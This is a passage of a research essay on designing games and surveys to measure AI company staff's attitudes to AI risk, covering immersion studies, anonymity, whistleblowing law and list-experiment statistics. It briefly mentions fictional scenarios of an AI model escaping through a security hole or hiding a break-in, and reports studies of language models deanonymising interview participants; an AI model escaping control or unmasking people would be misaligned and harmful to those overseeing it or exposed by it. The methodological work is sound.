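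Larger studies have since found a link between people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two volunteers or one other would get a real electric shock, and their answers to written dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. Bostyn describes the connection as "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports that people's answers to imaginary trolley problems predicted their choices four to five years later, when other participants' money was at stake.

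About a third of the people in the shock experiment changed their decision when they faced it a second time, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Players could do the same in a game with several release decisions. A player who delays the first model might release the second because she thinks the company, or the patients, have waited long enough. Averaging the two choices would make her look undecided, even though she may have a firm view about fairness.

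Even a game that predicted behavior perfectly might not measure attitudes. An engineer may believe that her company should delay a release but still help launch it because her manager is watching. A very realistic game might reproduce her decision to help, but she would have expressed her attitude to the risk in her questionnaire answers.

### A game that absorbed people less than a page of text

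Games aren't always more immersive than text, although we have assumed so until now. Van ’t Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game*, using *Against All Odds*, a game meant to increase empathy for refugees. The player flees a military regime, packs a bag in two minutes and has to decide whether to leave an injured friend on a mountain path.

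In the first experiment, with about 130 students, the game scored 5.1 out of 7 for immersion, compared with 5.8 for an excerpt from a television programme about refugees and 6.0 for a newspaper interview. The three differed in content as well as format, so the second experiment, with 94 students, compared the game with a written account of the same events. The text scored 5.5 and the game 4.0. Players in both experiments were not clearly more willing to help refugees than a control group that had seen nothing.

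The third experiment isolated the effect of playing by having 161 pupils at two Dutch schools either play the game or watch an edited recording of someone else playing it. Players had a stronger sense of being in the character's body (4.5 against 4.0), but watchers thought the character was more similar to themselves. Willingness to help fell from 4.6 to 4.2 among players and hardly changed among watchers.

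Van ’t Riet and colleagues suggest that working out what to do next may have distracted players from the refugees. The rules may also have irritated them. A player who stays with the injured friend ends up dead or in prison and has to repeat the level, so the game punishes loyalty when one might expect it to encourage it. A game about AI that makes players restart whenever they delay a release could irritate them in the same way.

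In earlier experiments with *Darfur is Dying*, a game about the war in western Sudan, players were more willing to help than people who read about the crisis or watched the game, so one disappointing game doesn't show that games can't persuade. But a designer can't assume that adding graphics and controls makes a scenario more immersive, since a well-written page might absorb people more.

### What stories about disasters do

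Stories change attitudes by a moderate amount on average. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (2016) combined experiments that compared people who had encountered a story with people who hadn't. The correlation between encountering the story and holding attitudes in line with it was 0.19, equivalent to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the public were evenly split on delaying AI releases, that shift would raise support to about 65%. However, the control groups had no story, so those comparisons measure the story effect.

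The main source on absorption is *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014), in which Tom van Laer and colleagues combined results from 76 articles. People who were more absorbed in a story tended to have stronger emotions, fewer critical thoughts and attitudes closer to the story's. Much of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show how much of people's agreement with the story was due to absorption.

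In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would cause extreme events. The film may have been so far-fetched that it made milder predictions look like fiction too. A game about a robot uprising could likewise leave players more worried about AI but less convinced that it will cause a catastrophe, so researchers should ask about concern and likelihood separately.

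Research on stories about AI is harder to interpret. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018) found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who already disliked such weapons may have watched more of those films.

It is also unclear how long any change would last. Van ’t Riet and colleagues cite a game about homelessness that had no significant effect on attitudes immediately after play but did three weeks later. A researcher who questions players only at the end of a session could miss a delayed change or mistake a passing mood for a lasting change.

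### How to tell whether players are immersed

Most researchers measure immersion by asking people about it afterwards, and the result depends on what they ask. Van ’t Riet and colleagues defined immersion as wanting to keep going, and measured it with statements such as "I really wanted to finish the game". They used a different scale for the feeling of being in the character's body, which included "I lost myself in the game" and "I had no attention for the real world". Those two statements are closer to the usual meaning of immersion, which is absorption that shuts out the surroundings. The game scored lower than text and video on the first scale, but higher than a recording of the game on the second.

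Immersion can also be measured through players' behaviour. Charlene Jennett and colleagues, in *Measuring and Defining the Experience of Immersion in Games* (2008), tested how well people could switch from a game to a puzzle in the real world, and tracked players' eyes. A simpler method is to play an occasional tone and time how long players take to press a key, since absorbed players should respond more slowly. Players who are struggling with the controls would also respond more slowly, which is a reason to ask about difficulty as well.

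Asking players "How absorbed are you right now?" in the middle of a game makes them less absorbed. They have to stop and notice the room, and the pause gives them time to find holes in the story, so they are less immersed when they make their later choices. Asking at the end avoids this but relies on memory, and a dramatic final scene may change how players remember the previous half hour. Researchers can test whether the interruption affects later choices by interrupting a random half of the players and comparing their later choices with those of the rest.

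A more serious mistake is to compare the answers of more and less immersed players and treat the difference as the effect of immersion. People who already worry about AI may find a game about it more gripping. Suppose 100 worried and 100 relaxed people play, and the game changes nobody's mind. Eighty percent of the worried players and 30% of the relaxed ones choose to delay a release, as they would have on paper. If 60 of the worried players and 40 of the relaxed ones become deeply immersed, 60% of the immersed players will choose delay (48 + 12 out of 100), compared with 50% of the others (32 + 18 out of 100). The 10-point gap arises only because more of the worried players became immersed.

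Something similar happened in the Dutch schools. Pupils who felt more present in the character's body seemed slightly more willing to help refugees afterwards, with a correlation of 0.17 after adjusting for other factors. But pupils who were willing to help beforehand had also felt more present. When the researchers allowed for that earlier willingness, the correlation fell to -0.02.

Asking about attitudes before play therefore helps, but it can't account for everything that makes a person both worried about AI and easily absorbed in a game, such as a love of science fiction. Researchers can account for all such traits only by randomly assigning people to the full game or a plain version.

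### Why staff and the public may react differently

The most relevant evidence on professionals comes from people who deal with emergencies. One experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review gave the footbridge dilemma to 60 people, including paramedics and fire service commanders. In virtual reality, the professionals' hearts raced less than the other participants', and they felt less regret after pushing the man. Despite being calmer, they chose to push him about as often as the others, and both groups chose this more often in virtual reality than in text.

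Applying this to AI company staff is guesswork, since they have expertise in AI but not necessarily any experience of emergencies. They probably question the story more than the public does. An engineer who sees a fictional model escape through a security hole that her own company closed years ago may dismiss everything that follows, while a member of the public has no reason to notice the hole and may accept the whole scenario. Staff have also spent years reading and arguing about the subject, so a single vivid scene may sway them less. In the survey of the Harvard audience, the attendees who had known least most often raised their estimates of the risk.

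A realistic game could have the opposite effect on staff. Van Laer and colleagues found that people become more absorbed in stories about things they know. A scene with a believable test report and an impatient product manager might remind an engineer of a launch she regretted, while a member of the public would find it dull. The engineer's choice would then draw on real experience, but it might reflect that one launch rather than her general view of AI risk.

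If immersion affects the two groups differently, it can create a disagreement between them. Suppose half of each group would favour delay when asked on paper, and the full game raises support by 10 percentage points among the public but only two among staff. Support would then be 60% among the public and 52% among staff, and a researcher who had used only the full game would report that staff worry less about AI than the public does. To rule that out, she has to measure the effect of immersion separately in each group, which means recruiting enough staff for two versions of the game.

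## Recruiting lab staff and keeping them anonymous

AI company staff are unlikely to play any version of a game if they think their employer could find out what they chose. Deleting names may not be enough to keep players anonymous, because a game records much more about a player than a questionnaire does, and some of those records can identify her.

### What a game records

A paper questionnaire with 20 questions records only 20 ticked answers, but a browser game of the same length may store the time of every click, the order in which the player opened documents, how long she hesitated and everything she typed. If the log shows that someone stopped playing at 14:28 on a Tuesday, a manager who remembers who came to the 14:30 meeting can narrow down who the player was.

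A talking character creates another way for players' views to leak, because their messages go to whichever company runs the language model. An OpenAI employee who chats with a character running on GPT would be sending her views on AI risk to her employer's servers. The designer can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the researcher's computers.

In group play, a player's colleagues also watch her. A private ballot hides her vote but not what she argued at the table. Mixing staff from several companies would separate her from her own team, though players might then accidentally reveal secrets to competitors.

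### Recognising a player by her movements

Virtual reality (VR) is the riskiest format for anonymity. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on five minutes of head and hand movements from each of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. They then tested the model on other sessions. It picked the right person out of the whole pool 94.33% of the time when given 100 seconds of movement, and 73.20% of the time when given 10 seconds. In pools of up to about 500 people, fixed traits such as height can be enough to identify someone, and most teams at AI companies are far smaller than that.

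Anyone trying to identify players of a research game this way would need an earlier recording with a name attached. The *Beat Saber* players had uploaded theirs to a public leaderboard, and an employer might have recordings of staff who use headsets at work. Matching is harder when the two recordings come from different games, but *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites an experiment that did it with 78.5% accuracy across five games.

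A new avatar and username don't stop VR players from being identified by their movements, as Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion privacy. The headset's maker, the game's developers, other players and anyone who holds a stored recording may have access to those movements. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) also identifies players from the amount of data that passes over the network, which is a reason not to play in the office. Since a page of text can absorb people more than a game does, a VR version for staff would need a very good justification.

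### Recognising a player by what she types

An ordinary browser game may record text, though it doesn't record body movements. Anthropic has published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with web search 33 of the transcripts in which the scientists discussed their past research. The model named 11 people, and nine of the names seemed right, although there was no answer key to check them against.

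Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real names they knew. After they removed names and links from the profiles, the model identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These people had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than most.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each interview was based on. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then tried the usual protection, masking the names of people, places and organisations. In a sample of transcripts that models had already identified, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3%.

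Real interviews were much harder to match to people. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) among 1,250 interviews from Anthropic. They may have missed some, and the artificial interviews described people with an unusually large public presence. Many AI researchers have one too, because they publish papers and post online.

An employer wouldn't need to search the web to identify a player, because it would be choosing among perhaps 40 people whose projects and writing it already knows. A remark like "we tried this on the spring model" could give the player away. Staff should therefore choose from prepared options. If the researcher needs their reasons, two readers can sort each typed answer into a category such as "fears an accident" or "distrusts regulators" and then delete the text. The game can also round its timings and store no dates.

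### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, faces most of the same problems with a survey it is running. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions are about speaking up, including what stops people, rather than attitudes to AI risk in general. Respondents can skip any question, even the one about where they work.

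AIWI checks employment without asking for names. It recruits through selected channels, asks simple questions that only insiders should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses. These checks should stop casual impostors, but a former employee could probably pass them all.

AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells staff that their answers therefore can't help or hurt their employer. This is a clever way to reduce loyalty's influence on their answers, but it prevents AIWI from reporting whether staff worry more at one company than at another. A wary employee may still have doubts, because AIWI publishes ratings of how open AI companies are about their whistleblowing policies, although it bases those ratings on public documents rather than survey answers.

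The survey page promises "no metadata collection" but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring could be harmless, such as recording how long someone spends on a page. But an engineer who notices the contradiction may still close the page, so a game should list exactly what it stores.

AIWI's *Publications* listed no report on this survey in July 2026. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave early results from a previous survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. For that survey, AIWI shared separate links for each company through its network and collected no names. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that the government would understand their concerns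 or act on them.

The strength of that last result depends on how many people answered. If 20 did, a random sample would have a one-in-twenty chance of including nobody who was confident in the government, even if 14% of all staff were. The respondents also came from the network of a whistleblowing group, so they weren't a random sample and may trust institutions less than their colleagues do.

### Proof of employment without a trail

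Staff who speak up often prefer to stay anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports that anonymous disclosures by AI insiders in a single year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But a researcher who doesn't ask for proof of employment may end up studying people who don't work at a lab. Suppose 200 people play, and 20 of them are campaigners who pose as staff and always choose to delay a release. If half of the 180 real employees choose delay, the game will show 55% support for delay instead of 50%.

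Checking work email addresses would keep the campaigners out, but the messages would pass through the employer's system. Even taking part can look suspicious. AIWI's *AI Companies* includes a former insider's account that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. Inviting everyone at a company would at least keep an invitation from revealing anything about the person who gets it.

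A researcher can avoid most of this conflict by dividing the work between two organisations:

1. A law firm checks each volunteer's staff badge and ticks her name off a list.
2. She picks one of several hundred identical sealed envelopes, each containing a random code.
3. Once all the volunteers have an envelope, a university opens the game online, and she enters her code from home.
4. The game accepts each code once, and the law firm destroys its list.

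The law firm knows who volunteered but not what they chose, and the university sees the choices without names. Even if the two combined their records, they would have no record of who took which envelope. The third step matters because a code would be easy to trace if someone used it an hour after the day's only visit. The scheme can't stop an employee from giving her code to a friend. Indirect questions, such as a list experiment, would add protection if the answers leaked, but they need many more players.

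### Forty people on one team

Removing names does little to keep people anonymous if the published results describe them precisely. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. In a small team, two vague facts can be enough. If all 40 members of a team play and the researcher splits the results by seniority and length of service, some of the groups may contain only one person.

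| | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Senior | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Manager | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 9 | 40 |

Two of the nine groups contain one person, so a result for either group is that person's answer. In the group of two, each manager can subtract her own answer from the group's result and learn the other's. Larger groups aren't always safe either. If all four long-serving managers chose to release the model, anyone who sees the group's result knows what each of them chose.

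Readers can also work out unpublished figures by subtracting one published figure from another. If 22 of the 40 people favour delay, and so do 18 of the 33 who aren't managers, then four of the seven managers do. Repeating the study creates the same problem. If one person leaves and support goes from 22 of 40 to 21 of 39, the team will have a good idea of how she voted.

These problems suggest some rules, which the researcher should fix before anyone plays and show to the volunteers:

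- Publish no result for a group of fewer than ten players. Ten is a judgement, and a nervous workforce may want 20.
- Split the results by one characteristic at a time.
- Check that nobody can recover a hidden group by subtraction, including from earlier reports.
- If everyone in a group gave the same answer, merge it with another group.
- Collect only the categories that the report will use. A game that never asks for exact length of service can't leak it.

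Under these rules, the researcher could compare the 16 junior staff with the 24 others, or the 15 newcomers with the 25 others. If only half the team played, she would usually have no split worth publishing and would have to combine teams or companies.

### Who volunteers

Anonymity may persuade more staff to play, but players could still differ from those who stay away. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 staff are highly concerned about AI risk. If 20% of them volunteer and 10% of the others do, 80 highly concerned people and 60 others will play. Then 57% of players are highly concerned (80 / 140), compared with 40% of staff.

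Doubling both participation rates would bring in 280 players and still give 57%. If the less concerned staff were more likely to play, at 20% against 10% for the more concerned staff, the figure would be 25%. Higher turnout helps when it is so high that one group can't be much more likely to play than the other.

| | Low turnout | High turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned staff who play, out of 400 | 80 | 320 |
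| Other staff who play, out of 600 | 60 | 420 |
| Share of players who are concerned | 57% | 43% |
| Possible share among all 1,000 staff | 8% to 94% | 32% to 58% |

The last row assumes that the researcher knows nothing about the people who didn't play, so it ranges from none of them being concerned to all of them. The low-turnout column uses the 14% turnout that Field and colleagues got for their interviews with AI researchers. Weighting the results could correct for differences in seniority or department, but not for a difference in concern between engineers of the same rank who played and those who didn't. Recruiting from the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would make the imbalance in concern worse.

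Nobody seems to have tested whether a game attracts different AI company staff than a survey does. A game might bring in people who are curious about games but would ignore a survey on AI risk, including some sceptics. It might also put off people who find the idea childish, as well as managers and parents of young children, who are less likely to have a free hour. A neutral invitation to "a study of decisions at AI companies" should attract a wider mix than one that mentions catastrophe, though the consent form would need to explain the subject before play.

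A researcher could test whether a game and a survey attract different people by inviting a random half of a company's staff to each and opening both with the same two questions. If 55% of the game's volunteers and 45% of the survey's favour delay before anyone has played, the formats have probably attracted different people, provided the groups are large enough. Both figures could still differ from the percentage among all staff.

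### Who should run the study

The sponsor named on the invitation affects who accepts and how frankly they answer. Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing sponsors among AI company staff, so most of this table is inference.

| Sponsor | Reasons to trust it | Reasons not to | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | It can reach everyone and give them time to play | It controls pay and jobs | High turnout, guarded answers |
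| University | An ethics board oversees it | AI companies may fund some of its research | Low turnout, franker answers |
| Government institute | It has official standing and may have secure systems | It may help to regulate the employer | Answers meant to influence policy |
| Campaign group | It understands the risks of speaking up | It wants a particular result | Many worried volunteers, few sceptics |

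When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff, it could easily reach the right people, but it also knew who had given which answer and went back to some of them. A university can also recruit participants in large numbers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a survey from University College London of more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, though AI researchers as a whole have less to fear from being identified than the staff of a few companies.

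Sponsors can also share the work. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. For a game, a university could hold the data, while several employers confirm in writing that they will let staff take part and won't ask for individual records. Anthropic had a veto over publication of METR's review, and no employer should get one over the game's results. Staff may still distrust a study that their employer has approved, but without approval many will worry about their contracts.

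### What a scenario must not ask

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to share company secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even without revealing a secret. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting against a lifelong non-disparagement clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said that the clause would not bind new hires after they left, but existing contracts stayed the same.

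It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause in court, but it may deter staff from taking part either way. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an employee who thinks the clause is meant "to basically intimidate people" whether or not a court would uphold it.

Staff have seen that refusing to sign such agreements can put their shares at risk. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign one, before the company backed down (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Contact with outsiders can also look risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and one of them says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups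 (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

Whistleblower laws probably wouldn't protect a player who revealed a secret in a game. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the main California statute covers reports of lawbreaking made to the government or inside the company, but not reports of serious risks that break no law. A newer California law, SB 53, does cover catastrophic risks. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes protection for reports made inside the company, to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities. Revealing a secret in a university's game doesn't fit any of these categories. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that SB 53 defines covered employees as only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical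 safety incidents.

The game therefore has to keep players from revealing anything in the first place. Its questions can cover what companies should do, which measuring attitudes requires anyway, and leave out what the player's own company has done or plans to do.

| Don't ask | Problem | Ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Has your company released a model that failed a safety test? | It asks for a secret | Should a company release a model that failed this test? |
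| Is your company reckless? | A yes could count as disparagement | How much delay should companies accept for more testing? |
| When will AI be able to do your job? | The answer may draw on unreleased models | Should companies let AI do this job without human checks? |
| What would your manager do here? | It identifies a colleague | What should the manager in this story do? |

A fictional scene can also resemble a real event too closely. If the company in the game hides a break-in by its own AI while a player's employer is quietly dealing with something similar, her choice may reveal more than she or the designer intended. Building each scene from published incidents reduces that risk. Volunteers should also be able to read every scene and question before they sign up, so that they can check the material against their contracts or show it to a lawyer. Some will use the preview to plan answers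 that look good, but staff would probably have recognised what the game was about without it.

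## Testing the game before trusting its results

Staff may feel safe enough to play a game and still make choices that don't reflect their opinions. Before relying on the results, the researcher needs an experiment in which similar people express the same opinion in different ways. The lecture slides *Sensitive Questions* (Imai, 2015) list three ways to check such methods: compare the answers with a known truth, compare several methods with each other, or see which answers predict behaviour. Nobody knows the true answer for an attitude to AI risk, so the study has to use the other two.

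### Six groups and one bill

The opinion could be support for delaying AI systems larger than today's by about a year, as the bill in the residents' panel game would do. The researcher randomly assigns volunteers to six groups.

| Group | What people do | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Named questionnaire | Say whether they support the bill, under their own names | The starting point |
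| Anonymous questionnaire | Answer the same question without names | Against the named group: what people hide when the researcher can identify them |
| List experiment | Give a count that hides their answer | Against the anonymous group: what people hide because they don't trust anonymity |
| Plain-text game | Read the story and vote | Against the list: the effect of turning a question into a choice |
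| Full game, catastrophic ending | Play, see a disaster, then vote | With the benign game, against the text: immersion |
| Full game, benign ending | Play, see things go well, then vote | Against the catastrophic game: the story effect |

In both versions, a company trains a larger system before the panel decides, because an ending can only affect a vote that comes after it. The system either shuts down the country's hospitals or helps them diagnose a rare disease without any trouble. Half of the plain-text readers get each ending. Everyone in the study, including the questionnaire groups, first reads the same paragraph of facts about the bill, so that players don't simply know more about it than the other groups.

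The game has no points and every player is an ordinary resident, so the effects of incentives and roles should be small. A designer who wants points or roles also needs groups that play without them. The comparison between the nuclear wargame SIGNAL and a survey had no such groups.

Half of each group also takes a survey two weeks before the game. The survey shows how each person's answer changes, but taking it could affect how they vote, since people like to be consistent. If 74% of unsurveyed players support the bill after the disaster and 66% of surveyed players do, taking the survey probably made some players stick to their earlier answers.

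A month later, everyone answers the same anonymous questionnaire. If the two full-game groups now agree, the story effect has worn off. Some people will change their answers even without a game, and the questionnaire groups show how many. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a survey of 2,058 Americans that repeated earlier tasks in its last round to measure how consistently people answered.

Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, but it takes place after people volunteer, so it can't correct for self-selection.

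### Asking without learning anyone's answer

In a list experiment, half of the group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee today", "I cycled to work this week" and "I have lived in three countries". The other half sees the same statements plus "I support the bill". People say how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

share who support the bill = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

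If the averages are 2.05 and 1.50, the difference is 0.55, so about 55% support the bill. The researcher never learns who they are, except that anyone who reports four out of four reveals her support. A good list therefore includes statements that are rarely true of the same person. In a telephone survey in Mississippi, *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro) put paying union dues on the same list as giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement.

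The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. The researcher can partly check this. The extra statement can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, so if clearly more people report zero on the longer list, something has gone wrong.

Randomised response hides answers behind chance instead. Each person privately tosses a coin and says "yes" if it lands on heads *or* if she supports the bill. A "yes" therefore reveals little about her. About half the group gets heads, which gives:

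share saying yes = ½ + ½ × share who support the bill

share who support the bill = 2 × share saying yes − 1

If 77.5% say yes, support is 55%. In the original version, which Stanley Warner published in 1965, each person gets the statement "I support the bill" with probability *p* and "I oppose the bill" otherwise. She says whether her statement is true without revealing which one she got.

share who support the bill = (share saying true + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

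The crosswise model uses the same formula without a coin or dice. Respondents get the sensitive question along with a harmless one for which we know how likely a yes is, such as whether their mother was born in January or February. They report only whether their two answers are the same.

### How much people usually hide

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) provide the largest body of evidence in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. They compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases and found that the gap was typically below 10 percentage points. Direct questions gave figures 3.5 points lower on average than list experiments where researchers expected people to deny something, according to the paper's *Errata*, and about 12 points higher where researchers expected people to claim something falsely.

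| Topic | Average gap between direct question and list |
|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 14 points too high |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 8 points too low |
| Selling one's vote | 8 points too low |
| Voting in an election | 7 points too high, but could be zero |
| Racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice | No clear gap |

Other reviews also find modest gaps. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* covers 54 studies of list experiments and finds an average gap of 8.9 points. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found an average gap of 4.9 points across 141 questions.

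Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold: they have someone in mind who might judge them, they think that person could learn or guess their answer, they believe that person prefers a particular answer, and they expect bad consequences for giving a different one. Most members of the public meet few of these conditions when asked about AI regulation. An AI company employee can meet all four, with her employer as the judge, so the results on authoritarian regimes may be the closest comparison. But a company can't imprison anyone, and its preferred answer is often less obvious than a dictator's.

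Testing a game on the public can show how its story and immersion affect votes, but not whether it makes people franker, since most people have little to hide on this subject. Testing for frankness requires people who worry about how their employer would react to their answers, and they are much harder to recruit.

The averages may also understate how much people hide, because people can be guarded in list experiments too. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this using a 2011 Mississippi vote on declaring that life begins at conception, where "no" was the awkward answer to admit. They surveyed voters in 19 counties where they expected the awkwardness to be greatest, and compared the answers with the official count.

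| Source | Share voting "no" |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% |
| List experiment | 44% |
| Randomised response | 63% |
| Official result | 65% |

The survey figures are unadjusted and leave out people who didn't answer. A researcher with only the direct question and the list would have concluded that people hid about 4 points, when the real gap was 25.

Randomised response gave an estimate very close to the truth, but perhaps partly by luck. In a practice round where everyone should have said "yes", about 8% said "no". The same mistake in the main question would have moved the estimate towards the truth by inflating the "no" vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared counties for signs of this and found none.

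A more recent survey raises the same doubt about lists. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 workers on the research platform Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, which was not significantly different.

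But the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users showed that 68% had used AI on a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like those 408, at least 43% of all the workers had used AI on a study (0.63 × 0.68), about three times the list's estimate. The direct question and the list can therefore give similar estimates that are both far off. Many workers may have forgotten, since most of the 408 had used AI on fewer than 2% of their submissions.

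### An invented result, step by step

Suppose the six groups give these results.

| Group | Share favouring the slowdown | Step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named questionnaire | 40% | | |
| Anonymous questionnaire | 50% | | |
| List experiment | 55% | Candour, from named to list | +15 |
| Plain-text game | 57% | Choice format | +2 |
| Average of the two full games | 61% | Immersion | +4 |
| Full game, catastrophic ending | 72% | Story | +11 |
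| Full game, benign ending | 50% | Story | −11 |

Candour accounts for 15 points, 10 of which appear when names are removed. Immersion is the difference between the text and the average of the full game's two endings, because each ending moves votes in a different direction. The endings are 22 points apart, so each is 11 points from their average.

A researcher with fewer groups could easily misread the results. Candour accounts for less than half of the 32-point gap between the named questionnaire and the catastrophic game, but if she had run only those two, she might have announced that staff are far more worried than they admit. Several effects cancelled out between the anonymous questionnaire and the benign game, so with only that pair she would have found 50% in both and might have concluded that the game changes nothing.

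### What the subtraction assumes

The 15 points measure candour only if people answer the list honestly. If the list reveals only part of what they hide, as in Mississippi, the rest will show up in a later step or not at all.

The estimate that the choice format adds 2 points assumes that players are as candid as people answering the list. If they are only as candid as people filling in the anonymous questionnaire, the format adds 7 points (57 − 50), and the game and list results are close by coincidence. The results from these groups cannot rule this out.

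Treating the story's effect as 11 points either way assumes that both endings shift support equally. If, for example, 54% of players would support the bill before seeing an ending, the disaster would add 18 points and the good news would take away only 4. A seventh group that votes with no ending would show how much each ending changes support.

The effect of immersion may also depend on the story. The 57% for plain text could combine 62% among people who read about the disaster and 52% among those who read the good news. Playing would then add 10 points after a disaster and subtract 2 after good news, so the average effect of 4 points would describe neither group. The researcher should therefore report all four combinations of format and ending.

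Finally, people must be about equally likely to finish each version. If 100 players are evenly split on the bill, and all 50 supporters finish but 20 opponents get bored and leave, the game will show 63% support (50 / 80) even though nobody has changed their mind.

### How many people it takes

Random assignment leaves some differences between the groups, and the standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance. For a direct question answered by 400 people, of whom 40% say yes, it is:

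√(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

A list experiment is much noisier, because the harmless statements add variation of their own and only half of the people see the sensitive one. If the harmless counts have a variance of 1 and 55% support the bill, the standard error for 400 people is:

√(1 / 200 + (1 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 200) = 0.106, or 10.6 points

The true figure behind the list's 55% estimate could therefore easily be anywhere from 34% to 76%. Randomised response with one coin has a smaller error, about 4.2 points, but only if people follow the instructions.

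To have an 80% chance of telling 40% from 50% at the usual significance threshold, a researcher needs this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385

The same reasoning gives the numbers for the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% confidence interval with 400 per group | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous | 10 | 3 to 17 | 385 in each |
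| Named and list | 15 | −6 to 36 | 400 named, about 2,000 for the list |
| List and plain text | 2 | −19 to 23 | Nearly 90,000 for the list alone |
| Plain text and full game | 4 | −2 to 10 | About 2,400 in each format |
| Catastrophic and benign endings | 22 | 15 to 29 | About 75 with each ending |

With 400 people per group, only the effects of anonymity and the story are clear. The 15-point difference in candour, which is the main reason for building the game, could be due to chance. The 2-point difference for choice format is too small for any realistic study to detect, and the researcher should say so instead of reporting it as a finding.

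Blair and colleagues judged 98 of the 264 list experiments they examined so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is the better choice only if the bias in answers to a direct question exceeds 5.6 points, according to the *Errata*.

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two different lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. This roughly halves the variance, so 1,000 people would be enough instead of 2,000.

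*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows how to combine a list experiment with a direct question. If 40% of people openly support the bill, the researcher needs the list only for the other 60%. If the list shows that a quarter of them secretly agree, total support is 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 55%. With 400 people, the standard error falls from 10.6 to about 8.3 points. The method assumes that nobody falsely claims to support the bill, which is doubtful at a company whose leaders talk about AI risk.

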